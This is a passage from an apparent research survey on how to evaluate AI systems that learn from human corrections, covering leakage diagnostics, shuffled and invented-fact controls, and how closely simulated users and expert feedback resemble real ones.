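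The other half of the theorem concerns credit that the matcher gives wrongly. When the system is given the wrong request, some of its questions will still be relevant by luck, and even a perfect matcher would credit them. Subtracting this lucky credit from the total leaves the wrong credit. The theorem also limits how far this result can differ from the wrong credit in normal use, but the limit is useful only if the system's questions hardly depend on the request. If the system asks three questions, and each has probability *p* of coming from a routine that ignores the request, the limit is 2(1 − p³). This is about 0.06 for p = 0.99 but about 0.54 for p = 0.9, which is too loose to be very informative about a share between 0 and 1.

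### What the diagnostics found

Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested the diagnostics on AmbiTab, a suite of 8,380 incomplete requests that they adapted from existing text-to-SQL datasets and grouped into six sets. Qwen3-8B generated the questions, a larger Qwen model wrote the SQL, and either Qwen3-14B or Gemma-3-27B simulated the user.

To check that the leak test could detect a deliberate leak, researchers compared responders that could read the full reference query with responders that couldn't, leaving the matcher unchanged. Access to the query raised the diagnostic for the demanding asking policy by up to 10.4 points and the responder diagnostic by up to 7.1. The responder diagnostic rose clearly in six of the ten combinations of dataset and simulated user. On the smallest dataset, with 187 requests, neither diagnostic changed detectably, with an uncertainty of about two or three points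 in each direction. An evaluation with a few hundred corrections could therefore miss a modest leak.

Changing the simulated user had a larger effect. On AmbiQT, where the missing detail is which of two similar columns the user means, the system succeeded on 57.7% of requests with Qwen3-14B as the user and 69.3% with Gemma-3-27B. The credit given to questions about the wrong database rose from 9.9% with Qwen to 70.9% with Gemma. Qwen was slightly stricter than the fixed reference stand-in, which gave 13.1%, while Gemma credited most questions regardless of topic. On some datasets, Gemma gave full credit to the policy that only asks for clarification and elaboration.

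The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't measure how much of the higher success rate came from leakage. Another result suggests that Gemma's generous matching contributed. When a script asked plainly about every missing detail, success on AmbiQT was nearly the same with Qwen as the user (74.6%) as with Gemma (73.0%). Gemma's advantage appeared only when the system asked its own, less precise questions. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a real user can also understand an imprecise question.

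Leakage also depends on the system under test. After the researchers trained the asking model to ask better questions, without using Gemma in the training, Gemma's credit for questions about the wrong database rose by another 11 points on AmbiQT, compared with 3.7 for the stand-in. The asking model had apparently learned phrasings that Gemma's matcher credits regardless of the task. A simulated user may therefore fail the test with one system even if it passes with another.

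### Adapting the method to stored pairs

Ghoroghchian and colleagues note that their setup can be generalised, but they prove the theorem only for systems that ask questions first and then solve the task. PatchRAG asks nothing. GPT-4 writes each correction in advance, and the researchers choose which questions get one. The following adaptation is therefore a proposal:

| Part of the database study | Equivalent for stored pairs |
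|---|---|
| The matcher decides which missing details a question is about | The researchers decide which test questions get a correction |
| The responder writes a reply | The feedback model writes the corrected answer |
| The stand-in returns stored values | A specialist writes an answer from the same question and documents |
| The verifier runs the SQL | The benchmark scores the system's later answer |

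Stored pairs have a practical advantage because a specialist can write each correction once for use with every system, since it stays the same whatever the system does. In a conversation, every new question needs a new reply, so replacing the simulated user means having a person present throughout.

The evaluator would replace the responder by using the specialist's answers instead of GPT-4's, while keeping GPT-4's paraphrases and the passages the same. If the system scores 50% with GPT-4's answers and 46% with the specialist's, the answers account for 4 points of leakage. If both conditions correct the same questions, the second bracket of the formula is zero, and the 4 points are the whole leakage.

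GPT-4 corrected every test question, which a real expert wouldn't have done. To estimate the second bracket, the evaluator would have to delete the pairs that no expert would have had reason to write and then measure how far the score falls. Which questions get corrected may matter more than how the answers are worded.

The extreme policies become two sets of instructions for the feedback model. Under the first, the model is told to provide everything that could help the system, which shows how much the arrangement could leak at worst. Under the second, it may only make a remark such as "check the latest document". This should produce almost no improvement, and any improvement must come from something other than the content of the answers. The theorem's second half doesn't apply here because it is about the questions a system asks.

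An evaluator who finds corrections that reveal too much can report the results with and without them. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this for feedback that gave learners the answer. Without that feedback, two of the differences between feedback styles were no longer statistically significant, but the main conclusion held. With stored pairs, the evaluator shouldn't remove every pair whose answer matches the label, because that would leave mostly wrong corrections.

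### Shuffling the corrections

Giving the system the wrong corrections is the closest equivalent of showing it the wrong request. Elgohary and colleagues did this with human comments on database queries. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), a simulation of how user feedback shapes AI models, explains why the control is useful. Permuting the feedback among users keeps its overall distribution but breaks the link between each model's audience and the feedback that updates that model.

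With a searchable memory, shuffling the order of the stored pairs has no effect, because the search will still find the right one. The evaluator has to shuffle the answers among the questions instead, so that the question about type B boilers is stored with the answer to a different question. Bang and colleagues didn't run this version, though their wrong-answer conditions are similar.

The swapped answers should be of the same kind, because a model can easily reject a city name as an inspection interval. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) took a similar precaution when testing whether model-written reviews of scientific papers were specific to each paper. For papers from the *Nature* journals, it compared each review with human comments on a different paper from the same journal and broad subject area. If the reviews had been generic,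 the swap would have made little difference.

For stored pairs, a score that stays high after shuffling would mean the corrections help for some general reason, such as showing the model how short its answers should be. A score far below the pre-feedback score would mean the system adopts whatever answer is stored with a matching question. Shuffling is a better control than blanking because it keeps the prompt in its normal form.

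The shuffling test can't distinguish a correction that leaks the answer from a legitimate one, since both stop helping when attached to the wrong question. Shuffling the engineer's own corrections would lower the score too.

### Replacing real facts with invented ones

A feedback model may have learned the label in training, and the match rate can be a sign of this. An evaluator can test for it by changing the fact itself. Suppose a public benchmark contains the boiler question, and the evaluator changes "six months" to "five months" in both the bulletin and the label. A feedback model that relies on the bulletin will write "five months", while one that relies on its training may still write "six months".

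In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how models answer questions about documents. They took 100 Wikipedia excerpts with 12 questions each and made ten fictitious versions of every excerpt. They used rules to keep each version coherent, so if a text mentioned fourteen casualties, for example, the injured and the dead had to add up to fourteen. They also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure that the invented names didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but people had to change nearly half of the question-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours.

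All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when a reasoning question's answer depended on the replaced facts. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Unfamiliar content seems to make the reasoning harder, so a lower score on invented facts doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answers. Evaluators should look for the old answer, because a correction that says "six months" when the altered bulletin says five is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower average score.

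Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, automated the method for a whole document collection. They built two parallel sets of more than 6,000 documents from the same facts, one with real names and one with invented names. If P_R is a model's score in the real world and P_S its score in the invented one, the *knowledge advantage gap* is

KA = P_R − P_S

A model's advantage from familiar facts is measured with and without access to the documents, to see how much of it remains when the model can look things up.

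Neither team applied the method to corrections, so its use here is a proposal. The evaluator would alter the documents and labels, have the feedback model write new pairs from the altered passages, and compare the gain from corrections on the original and altered documents. A larger gain with the real facts would suggest that prior knowledge in the feedback model or the system was helping. The substitution has to cover the entire collection that the system searches. If only one bulletin changed, other documents would contradict it, and an invented name that appeared in only one passage would make the test too easy because a keyword search could find it.

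This test detects answers that the system recalls from memory, but not answers that it copies from the question-answer pair. GPT-4 would copy "five months" from the altered bulletin into the pair, and the system could still copy it from there.

### Asking questions whose answers should not change

A system that copies without judgment will also use a correction where it doesn't apply. If the assistant starts to answer "six months" for type A boilers as well, it has matched the wording of the stored question without accounting for which boilers that question covers.

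Researchers in *knowledge editing*, which changes particular facts in a model without full retraining, routinely test for this. *ALOE* (2026) lists the field's three criteria. The model should give the new fact when asked the original question (*efficacy*), give it when the question is reworded (*generalization*), and keep its answers to unrelated questions the same (*locality*). Changing someone's birthplace, for example, shouldn't affect what the model says about their employer. Testing the model on reworded questions after feedback measures only generalization.

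Failures of locality may not show up in the main score. In an example from *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), every method inserted the new fact, but the models edited with ROME and MEMIT then gave confused answers to unrelated prompts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes how repeated MEMIT edits cause increasing drift in unrelated behaviour.

Those methods change a model's weights, which PatchRAG doesn't do. But some editing methods keep the new facts in an outside store, and *ManiEdit* (2026) notes that these depend heavily on retrieving the right entry. A feedback memory has the same weakness, and each added pair is another candidate for the five places in the prompt. Hazoom and colleagues' check with random customer questions tested locality, but only for the search and mostly with easy cases.

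A harder version for stored pairs, also a proposal, would give each correction a near miss, meaning a question with similar wording but a different answer. For the boiler correction, this could be "What's the inspection interval for safety valves on type A units?" The evaluator would ask the near misses before and after adding the corrections and count how many answers change to the correction's answer. Asking the near misses twice without adding corrections would show how much the answers vary anyway. Repeating the test as the memory grows would also be useful, since a system may pass with 100 corrections and fail with 10,000.

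The quality of the near misses depends on how well their author knows where each correction stops applying. The engineer never said that her correction excludes type A, and a language model that has read only the bulletin might wrongly assume that the correction covers every boiler in the building.

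## How closely simulated corrections resemble real ones

Judging whether a synthetic correction helps too much requires some idea of how real people correct a system. The resemblance between simulated and real feedback, or *fidelity*, has four parts:

- *Timing*: does the simulator correct at the moments when a person would?
- *Content*: does it identify the same problem?
- *Form*: does it express the correction as a person would?
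- *Effect*: does the system under test end up with the same score?

A simulator can do well on one part and badly on another. A simulated safety engineer might object to the boiler answer at the right moment but complain that it cites no source, whereas the real engineer objected to the interval. PatchRAG's expert pairs are an extreme case of poor timing, since GPT-4 never stayed silent when the answer was right.

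### Timing and content

The most detailed check of timing and content comes from *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory for coding agents that turns a user's corrections, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing, into rules for later tasks. Most of its experiments use simulated users, each with a private profile that lists preferences, when they apply, and any exceptions. A language model reads the profile and the conversation so far, identifies the preferences that apply, decides whether to correct the agent, and checks for violations it overlooked. It then writes a correction or stays silent. Unlike GPT-4 in the PatchRAG study, this model responds to what the agent did.

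To compare this procedure with real people, it was run on held-out interactions from five AI researchers. The comparison covered 357 moments when one of the five had corrected the agent and 433 matched moments without a correction. Each measure is the average of five results, one for each person.

| Measure | What it means here | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real correction moments at which the simulator also corrected | 0.953 |
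| Specificity | Share of moments without a real correction at which the simulator also stayed silent | 0.940 |
| Precision | Share of simulated corrections that coincided with a real one | 0.864 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.906 |
| Rule recall | Share of real correction moments at which the simulator recovered the preference behind the correction | 0.668 |

The simulator was much better at timing corrections than at getting their content right. It made a correction at about 95% of the right moments but recovered the person's preference at only 67%. If silence counts as a failure to recover the preference, about 30% of its well-timed corrections were about something else, even though the procedure relies on a profile of preferences that works much like an answer key. A simulated domain expert would also need to know the subject.

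The high precision depends partly on the sample, in which 45% of the moments were real corrections. Suppose that only 5% of moments deserve correction. Out of 1,000 moments, the simulator would correct at about 48 of the 50 that deserve it. It would also correct at about 57 of the other 950, because its specificity of 0.940 means a false alarm 6% of the time. Only 48 of its 105 corrections, or about 46%, would then be justified. In general, if π is the share of moments that deserve correction, r is recall and s is specificity,

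precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s))

The share of corrections in real conversations varies with the setting. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 238,636 turns from real ChatGPT conversations, and it classed 14.15% as critiques. They also cite a study of coding agents whose users pushed back 44% of the time. The table applies the *TellOnce* rates to these shares. The last column replaces recall with rule recall in the formula's numerator.

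| Share of moments that deserve correction | Simulated corrections that are well timed | Simulated corrections that are well timed and about the right problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 32% |
| 14% | 72% | 51% |
| 44% | 93% | 65% |

These figures are approximate because they apply average rates to five people who evidently differed, since the same formula gives a precision of 93% with the sample's own balance, while the researchers measured 86.4%. Ordinary moments may also be easier to judge than the matched ones. If most are plainly uneventful, the simulator would raise fewer false alarms and its precision would be higher. A "false alarm" means only that the person stayed silent, and people let some errors pass, so some of the extra corrections may have been justified.

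Naous and colleagues tried to improve on prompting by training simulators on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, at three sizes. One version was trained only to write the user's next message. Another first wrote a private assessment of the assistant's answer, including a rating from 1 to 5 and a label of critique, praise or neutral. WildChat doesn't include such assessments, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from the conversations.

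The researchers tested the simulators on 4,000 held-out conversations. The table gives the F1 score, as a percentage, for critiquing at the same turns as real users.

| Size of Gemma 3 (parameters) | Prompted to act as a user | Trained on users' messages | Trained on messages and assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 billion | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 billion | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

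Training on real conversations greatly improved the small model but barely improved the largest one. Adding the assessments lowered F1 at every size, mainly because those simulators missed more critiques. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.0 with prompting alone, higher than any trained model. However, Gemini had also labelled the real messages and judged whether the simulated ones were critiques, which may have favoured it. Critiques made up an unusually high 37% of turns in the test set, so precision would be lower in ordinary use, as in the *TellOnce* calculation.

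### How people word their complaints

The broadest comparison of simulated users with real ones is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people through Prolific, a crowd-work site, to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task. Each participant read a description of the customer's goal, talked to the agent, and completed a survey about it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

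They summarise the resemblance in the *User-Sim Index* (USI), an average of six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

D1 covers communication style, D2 the amount of information given at each point, D3 questions and expressions of uncertainty, and D4 reactions to errors. Each of these averages several countable features. If a feature has frequency M in the simulated conversations and H in the human ones, its score is

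2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. That feature scores 2 × 1 / 30 × 100, or about 7. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping tasks by difficulty, then averaging the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations.

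The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. Communication style accounted for the largest part of the gap, with DeepSeek scoring 45.1 and people 87.4. DeepSeek came much closer on reactions to errors, scoring 87.6 to people's 93.5.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks because the index compares how often people and simulators use certain kinds of language across whole conversations, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. A simulator that complained as often as people do, but always about correct answers, would lose no points on D4. The USI therefore mostly measures form and effect, and a builder would need other evidence about timing or content.

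The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. It also proposed a different approach more often (19.1% against 8.4%), while people were more likely to blame the agent.

In one airline task, a human participant and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. The participant gave a reservation number that turned out to belong to a different trip, and wrote, "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation." After a second number also failed, the participant replied "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the number and asked the agent to help find it. It also told the agent to add three bags to the reservation on the screen, which was for another route. The participant said that something was wrong but never supplied the right answer, so those messages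 could not become a question-answer pair. GPT-4o's reply was clearer and more helpful, but it barely works as a correction.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found similar differences in coding and writing. They took real conversations from WildChat, identified each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how real and simulated users were distributed across them. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

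The divergence between two groups of real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The simulator closest to real users on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, at 0.411. That figure may be too low because the model's training data overlapped with the test conversations. A simple classifier could distinguish real from simulated behaviour with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

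The clusters also show that, in the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the ways users reject a proposed solution, ask for an alternative or point out an error, but not their tone. It rarely produced terse, commanding messages, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. Its corrections were also usually longer than real ones.

Telling a model to behave more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Mehri and colleagues had slightly more success by choosing at random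 between two simulators for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still eight times the figure for real users.

A simulator that does well on one kind of task can do poorly on another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, almost matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, with a divergence of 0.247, but scored only 46.9 on the USI in the customer-service study. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of such specialised models to difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. Builders therefore need to test a simulator on the task they plan to use it for.

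### Does the measured outcome change?

The customer-service agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and on up to 77.8% when a simulator did. The agent and the tasks were the same, so the 14-point difference comes from the change of customer. The agent's success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, and lower with the four specialised ones.

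A study that measures improvement may be less affected, but only if the simulator's influence is the same before and after. If an agent scores ten points too high both times, the error cancels when the scores are subtracted. In an evaluation like PatchRAG's, the simulated expert pairs are present only in the second measurement, so any extra help they provide is counted as part of the gain.

Simulators also give inflated ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent higher than they did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If one model both wrote the corrections and rated the later answers, its rating errors would therefore add to any errors in the corrections. Naous and colleagues' training brought some models' ratings more in line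 with people's. In 909 conversations that people had rated, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.244 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma model and from 0.295 to 0.401 for the middle one. The rise for the largest, from 0.343 to 0.383, was not statistically significant.

The benchmark's scoring did not match people's judgments either. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. As with the SPLASH queries, treating every mismatch as an error would mean correcting many answers that had satisfied the user. In some of these cases, though, the program was probably right and the user missed a failure that a specialist might have caught.

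Rankings of systems may survive better than the size of the gains. In addition to their simulated users, Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran a small test based on the real corrections of one person who used coding agents. They compared five conditions and measured how often the agent followed the person's preferences in later tasks:

| Method | Preferences followed, real corrections |
|---|---|
| No memory | 31.6% |
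| Mem0, a general-purpose memory | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules written out in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All rules written out in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Rules with explicit checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

With simulated users, the methods ranked in the same order as with real corrections for all three models on both benchmarks, except that writing out only the relevant rules did slightly better than writing out all of them instead of slightly worse. The sizes of the differences aren't comparable, because the tasks and scoring differed and the researchers wrote the rules in the prompt by hand for the test with real corrections. The real corrections also came from a single user. Still, the similar rankings are some evidence that simulated corrections with imperfect content can rank methods correctly when the differences between them are large.

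Naous and colleagues tested the effect of simulation in another way, by training a small assistant through conversations with different simulators. The assistant then answered real users' requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers against a list of requirements. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training and between 39.8% and 41.4% afterwards, depending on the simulator. The realistic simulators produced the best assistants, but by less than two points, so a crude simulator provided most of the benefit. Realism matters more when a simulator is used for testing, because its full error can carry over into the result. None of these experiments repeats the design of Yan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated comments and scored it on human ones.

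### Records of specialists correcting systems

Published records of specialists correcting an AI system are rare, and each one's use of the word "expert" needs checking. Ganguli, Deb and Banerjee (2025) built MARK, a feedback memory, and tested it on medical multiple-choice questions. A "subject matter expert" talked with the chatbot about 46 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, until it reached the right answer. The experts were the people who had created MARK, in an engineering group at Microsoft, and they could use the dataset's explanations of the correct answers. People wrote these corrections with something close to an answer key, so the corrections are poor evidence of what a physician would write from memory.

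The conversations are still useful as examples of form. They took 2.37 turns on average and never more than four. They averaged 131 words and ranged from 67 to 434, apparently including the chatbot's replies. The expert pair in the boiler example has 13 words and no turns.

A pair that stores only the question and its answer would leave out the error that the user corrects in one printed exchange. The question is about the concentration of tropicamide, a drug used in eye drops, and the options are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The chatbot says that none of them is typical, because the usual concentrations are 0.5% and 1%. The user replies, starting with "I believe", that 0.5–1% is the same as 0.005–0.01 in decimal form, and asks which option is correct without naming one. The chatbot then picks 0.01. Its facts were right from the start, but it had failed to convert a percentage into a decimal.

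It is also unclear what the system should learn from the exchange. Ganguli and colleagues use it as an example for the software that turns conversations into memories. The example memories include the drug's usual concentrations, but also a claim that the user prefers decimals for medical concentrations. The user had expressed no such preference and was only trying to match the options. The software produced about nine memories for each of the 46 conversations, where the PatchRAG method would store one pair.

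In a paper on learning from human guidance after deployment, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ARIA, an agent that checks whether a new customer is the same person as someone on a watchlist. In a study of TikTok's payment service, ARIA processed 11,846 real cases, and specialists from TikTok's compliance teams answered its questions as part of their normal job. ARIA assessed its own confidence and requested a decision, an explanation or a rule when that confidence was low. The specialists therefore did not have to notice errors themselves, and a mistake ARIA made with high confidence would have gone uncorrected.

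ARIA also did better when it could ask for more than the correct label. With a budget of 100 questions, He and colleagues compared full guidance, which included explanations and rules, with a version in which ARIA could ask only for the label. Full guidance raised the share of the 156 true matches that ARIA found from 79.5% to 83.3%, a gain of six people. It raised the share of non-matches that ARIA cleared from 71.4% to 74.2%, a gain of about 330. The explanations and rules evidently helped with later cases, and a set of question-answer pairs without them would not show this benefit.

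| | PatchRAG expert pair | MARK conversation | ARIA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | GPT-4 | The creators of MARK | TikTok compliance staff |
| Trigger | Every test question | A wrong answer from the chatbot | A question from the agent |
| Length | 13 words in the boiler example | 131 words on average | Not reported |
| Turns | None | 2.37 on average | Not reported, but the agent can ask again |
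| Likely ambiguity | Low: explicit question and answer | The chatbot may have to infer the answer | A new rule may not say which cases it covers |

The printed examples of ARIA's guidance are partly or wholly invented to protect customers' data. In one, an expert says that small spelling differences are acceptable for common Chinese names if the date of birth is exact. An older rule requires an exact spelling, and ARIA's follow-up question is whether the new rule replaces it or only adds an exception. The example illustrates a real kind of ambiguity but doesn't show how often it occurs.

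In ARIA's second experiment, on classifying clauses in public contracts, a language model played a senior lawyer and supplied the explanations. When ARIA asked for a label, the software returned the ground-truth label. No real experts took part, so only the TikTok results are evidence about learning from specialists. He et al. warn that a simulated expert may not reproduce the biases, occasional errors or depth of insight of a real one.

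### How far the results apply to domain experts

None of these studies compares a simulated domain expert with a real one on the same errors. The Prolific participants were ordinary adults in the United States acting out a script. They learned what the customer wanted from the instructions, and they lost nothing if the agent booked the wrong flight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to coding, research or clinical work, and that real users differ in expertise, patience and willingness to correct a system. WildChat's users had real goals, but we can't tell from the collection what they knew about the subject.

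The five researchers in the *TellOnce* check come closest to experts, since they probably understood the agent's work well. But they mostly corrected the agent's behavior to suit their own preferences, on which they are the final authority, whereas a safety engineer's claim about boilers can be wrong. Five people are also too few to show how much such users vary.

Some of the findings should still carry over. Excess politeness and long, complete sentences seem to come from the language models themselves, and a prompt that assigns the role of an engineer is unlikely to remove them. The size of the effect is much less certain. A crowd worker's "Wrong reservation" is both short and incomplete. The engineer's "No, six months since the 2024 bulletin" is just as blunt but contains the answer and the source. If experts are often terse in this way, a system would lose less by receiving their real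 words than the customer-service results suggest. But experts may assume that the reader knows their field and leave out even more.

### Which differences raise the gain and which lower it

The studies measured few of these effects on a system that learns from corrections, so most of the directions below are inferences.

| How simulated corrections differ from real ones | Likely effect on the measured gain |
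|---|---|
| They state the problem and the answer completely | Raises it, because the system has less to interpret |
| They cover errors that people would overlook or not bother to report | Raises it, because more later questions have a correction |
| The same model writes the corrections and rates the later answers | Raises the apparent quality of the answers |
| They address a different problem from the one a person would raise | Lowers it, if the later questions test the person's concern |
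| They "correct" answers that were already right | Lowers it if the new text is wrong or distracting, otherwise little effect |
| They accept an error or politely change the subject | Lowers it, because the system has nothing to learn from |
| They give an answer without the reason or the rule behind it | Lowers it on related questions, but may not affect a repeat of the same question |

Whether these differences raise or lower the gain overall depends on the kind of simulation. A conversational simulator can be wrong in all of these ways, and its excessive courtesy could hide an error that a real customer would have complained about. Stored question-answer pairs contain no courtesy and can't change the subject. They differ from real feedback mainly by being complete and covering every question, which both tend to raise the gain, and by giving no reasons, which tends to lower it.

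How much that last difference matters depends on what people ask later. PatchRAG's test repeats each corrected question in its original wording, so "six months" is enough to answer it. If a colleague asked whether the 2019 manual is still safe to use for other valves, the pair would help little, but the engineer's remark that the manual is out of date would answer the question directly. A test that included such questions would probably show a smaller gain from PatchRAG's pairs and a larger one from the engineer's own words.

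## Expert knowledge that a model-written correction may lack

In the boiler example, GPT-4 could write "six months" only because the 2024 bulletin was in its prompt. A feedback model can use the text it receives and its training, while the safety engineer can also use what she has seen on site, what colleagues have told her and how earlier decisions turned out. Her corrections are most valuable where the documents and the models are both wrong or lack the information, and a feedback model has nothing to base a correction on in those cases.

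In a constructed example, the firm's riverside site has hard water, and scale makes the relief valves stick. After one valve jammed, the technicians there began testing type B valves every three months but never wrote this down.

| Question (constructed) | What the documents contain | GPT-4's correction | The engineer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How often do we test the relief valve on a type B boiler?" | The bulletin gives six months | "Six months" | "Six months" |
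| "How often do we test it at the riverside site?" | The bulletin gives six months and doesn't mention the site | "Six months" | "Three months, because of the hard water" |

Using a stronger model would not fix the second row. GPT-4 may well be able to state that hard water leaves scale, and it might suggest testing more often if the prompt mentioned the water. But it has no access to information about this site's water or the three-month interval the technicians settled on. Its wrong answer would also look well supported, because it would come with a genuine bulletin.

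### Errors that models fix with and without feedback

The riverside case is extreme because no model could work out the answer. In milder cases, it is easier to measure how often feedback lets a model repair an error that it fails to repair unaided. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this with planted errors and real complaints in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They were responding to Liu and colleagues, who had found that answers rewritten using user feedback scored worse than answers written from scratch. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors suspected that the automatic grading was at fault.

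For the planted errors, they took 500 hard requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and assumed that OpenAI's o3 had answered them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four damaged versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one case, it changed a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. Annotators checked 64 of the 2,000 damaged answers and judged 92.2% of them clearly wrong.

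Gemini also wrote three messages about each error in the style of a hurried user. One included the fix, another only named the problem, and the third only indicated that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash or the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answer, with or without a message. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the message with the fix to judge whether the revision had corrected the error.

The real feedback came from public collections of conversations with chat assistants. A Qwen model picked out the users' complaints and corrections, and Gemini 3 Flash kept those that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It kept 47.9% of them, and an annotator agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample of 165. The test used 1,000 of these cases. The table gives the share of errors that each model fixed.

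| Model revising the answer | Type of error | Without feedback | With feedback | Share of remaining errors that feedback removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaint | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaint | 26% | 53% | 36% |

(For Qwen on planted errors, the running text of the paper has 42.7% and 77.9%. The figures above are from its tables, where they match the breakdown by type of error.)

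Feedback helped both models on both kinds of error. Working alone, Gemini left 30% of the real problems unfixed but only about 14% of the planted ones. This is expected because Gemini planted those errors itself and so could already tell the right version from the wrong one. An evaluation built on planted errors will therefore contain few cases where the model lacks the knowledge to fix the error, which are the cases where an expert is most useful. Qwen's results show a different weakness of planted errors, since the model made good use of messages that spelled out the fix but much less use of what real users wrote.

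Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested each of the vaguer messages on 400 planted errors. The full fix raised Qwen's success rate by 31.6 points, compared with 16.7 for naming the problem without the fix and 10.3 for saying only that the answer was wrong. The paper gives two sets of figures for Gemini, which put the gain from naming the problem at 6 or 9 points and the gain from saying only that the answer was wrong at about 3. This last message sometimes lowered the success rate. When the error was a swapped cause and effect, Gemini fixed 79.6% of errors with the message and 84.8% without any message.

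### Errors that a model can't fix are harder for it to judge

The grading did turn out to be a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions side by side, without seeing the feedback, and preferred the one written without feedback by 37.8% to 27.2% on planted errors and by 55.4% to 32.5% on real complaints. The rest were ties. Some of these preferences were reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. But on the 205 planted errors that only the revision with feedback had fixed, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer just 54.6% of the time. Revisions written without feedback changed style more and content less, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished writing.

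The researchers tested whether a model's weaknesses in repairing answers carry over to judging them. They used the 574 planted errors that Qwen had fixed with feedback but not without it, so in each pair of Qwen's answers, the one written with feedback was known to be better. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, picked the better answer in 87.7% of the cases where it could fix the same error without feedback, but in only 72.2% of the cases where it had needed feedback to fix it.

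Don-Yehiya and colleagues interpret the 15.5-point gap as *correlated failure*, meaning that the model tends to fail at both tasks on the same items. A simpler possible cause is that some errors are hard for any judge to spot. Testing a judge of similar ability from another developer would have helped to separate the two explanations. The lower figure also rests on at most 205 cases. Under either explanation, the automatic judge is least reliable on the items where outside feedback contributes most, so it will tend to undervalue that feedback.

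The results on real complaints are less certain than those on planted errors, because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "fixed" verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose a person and a model each mark 80% of revisions as fixed. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.81. If they agree on 76%, kappa is only 0.25.

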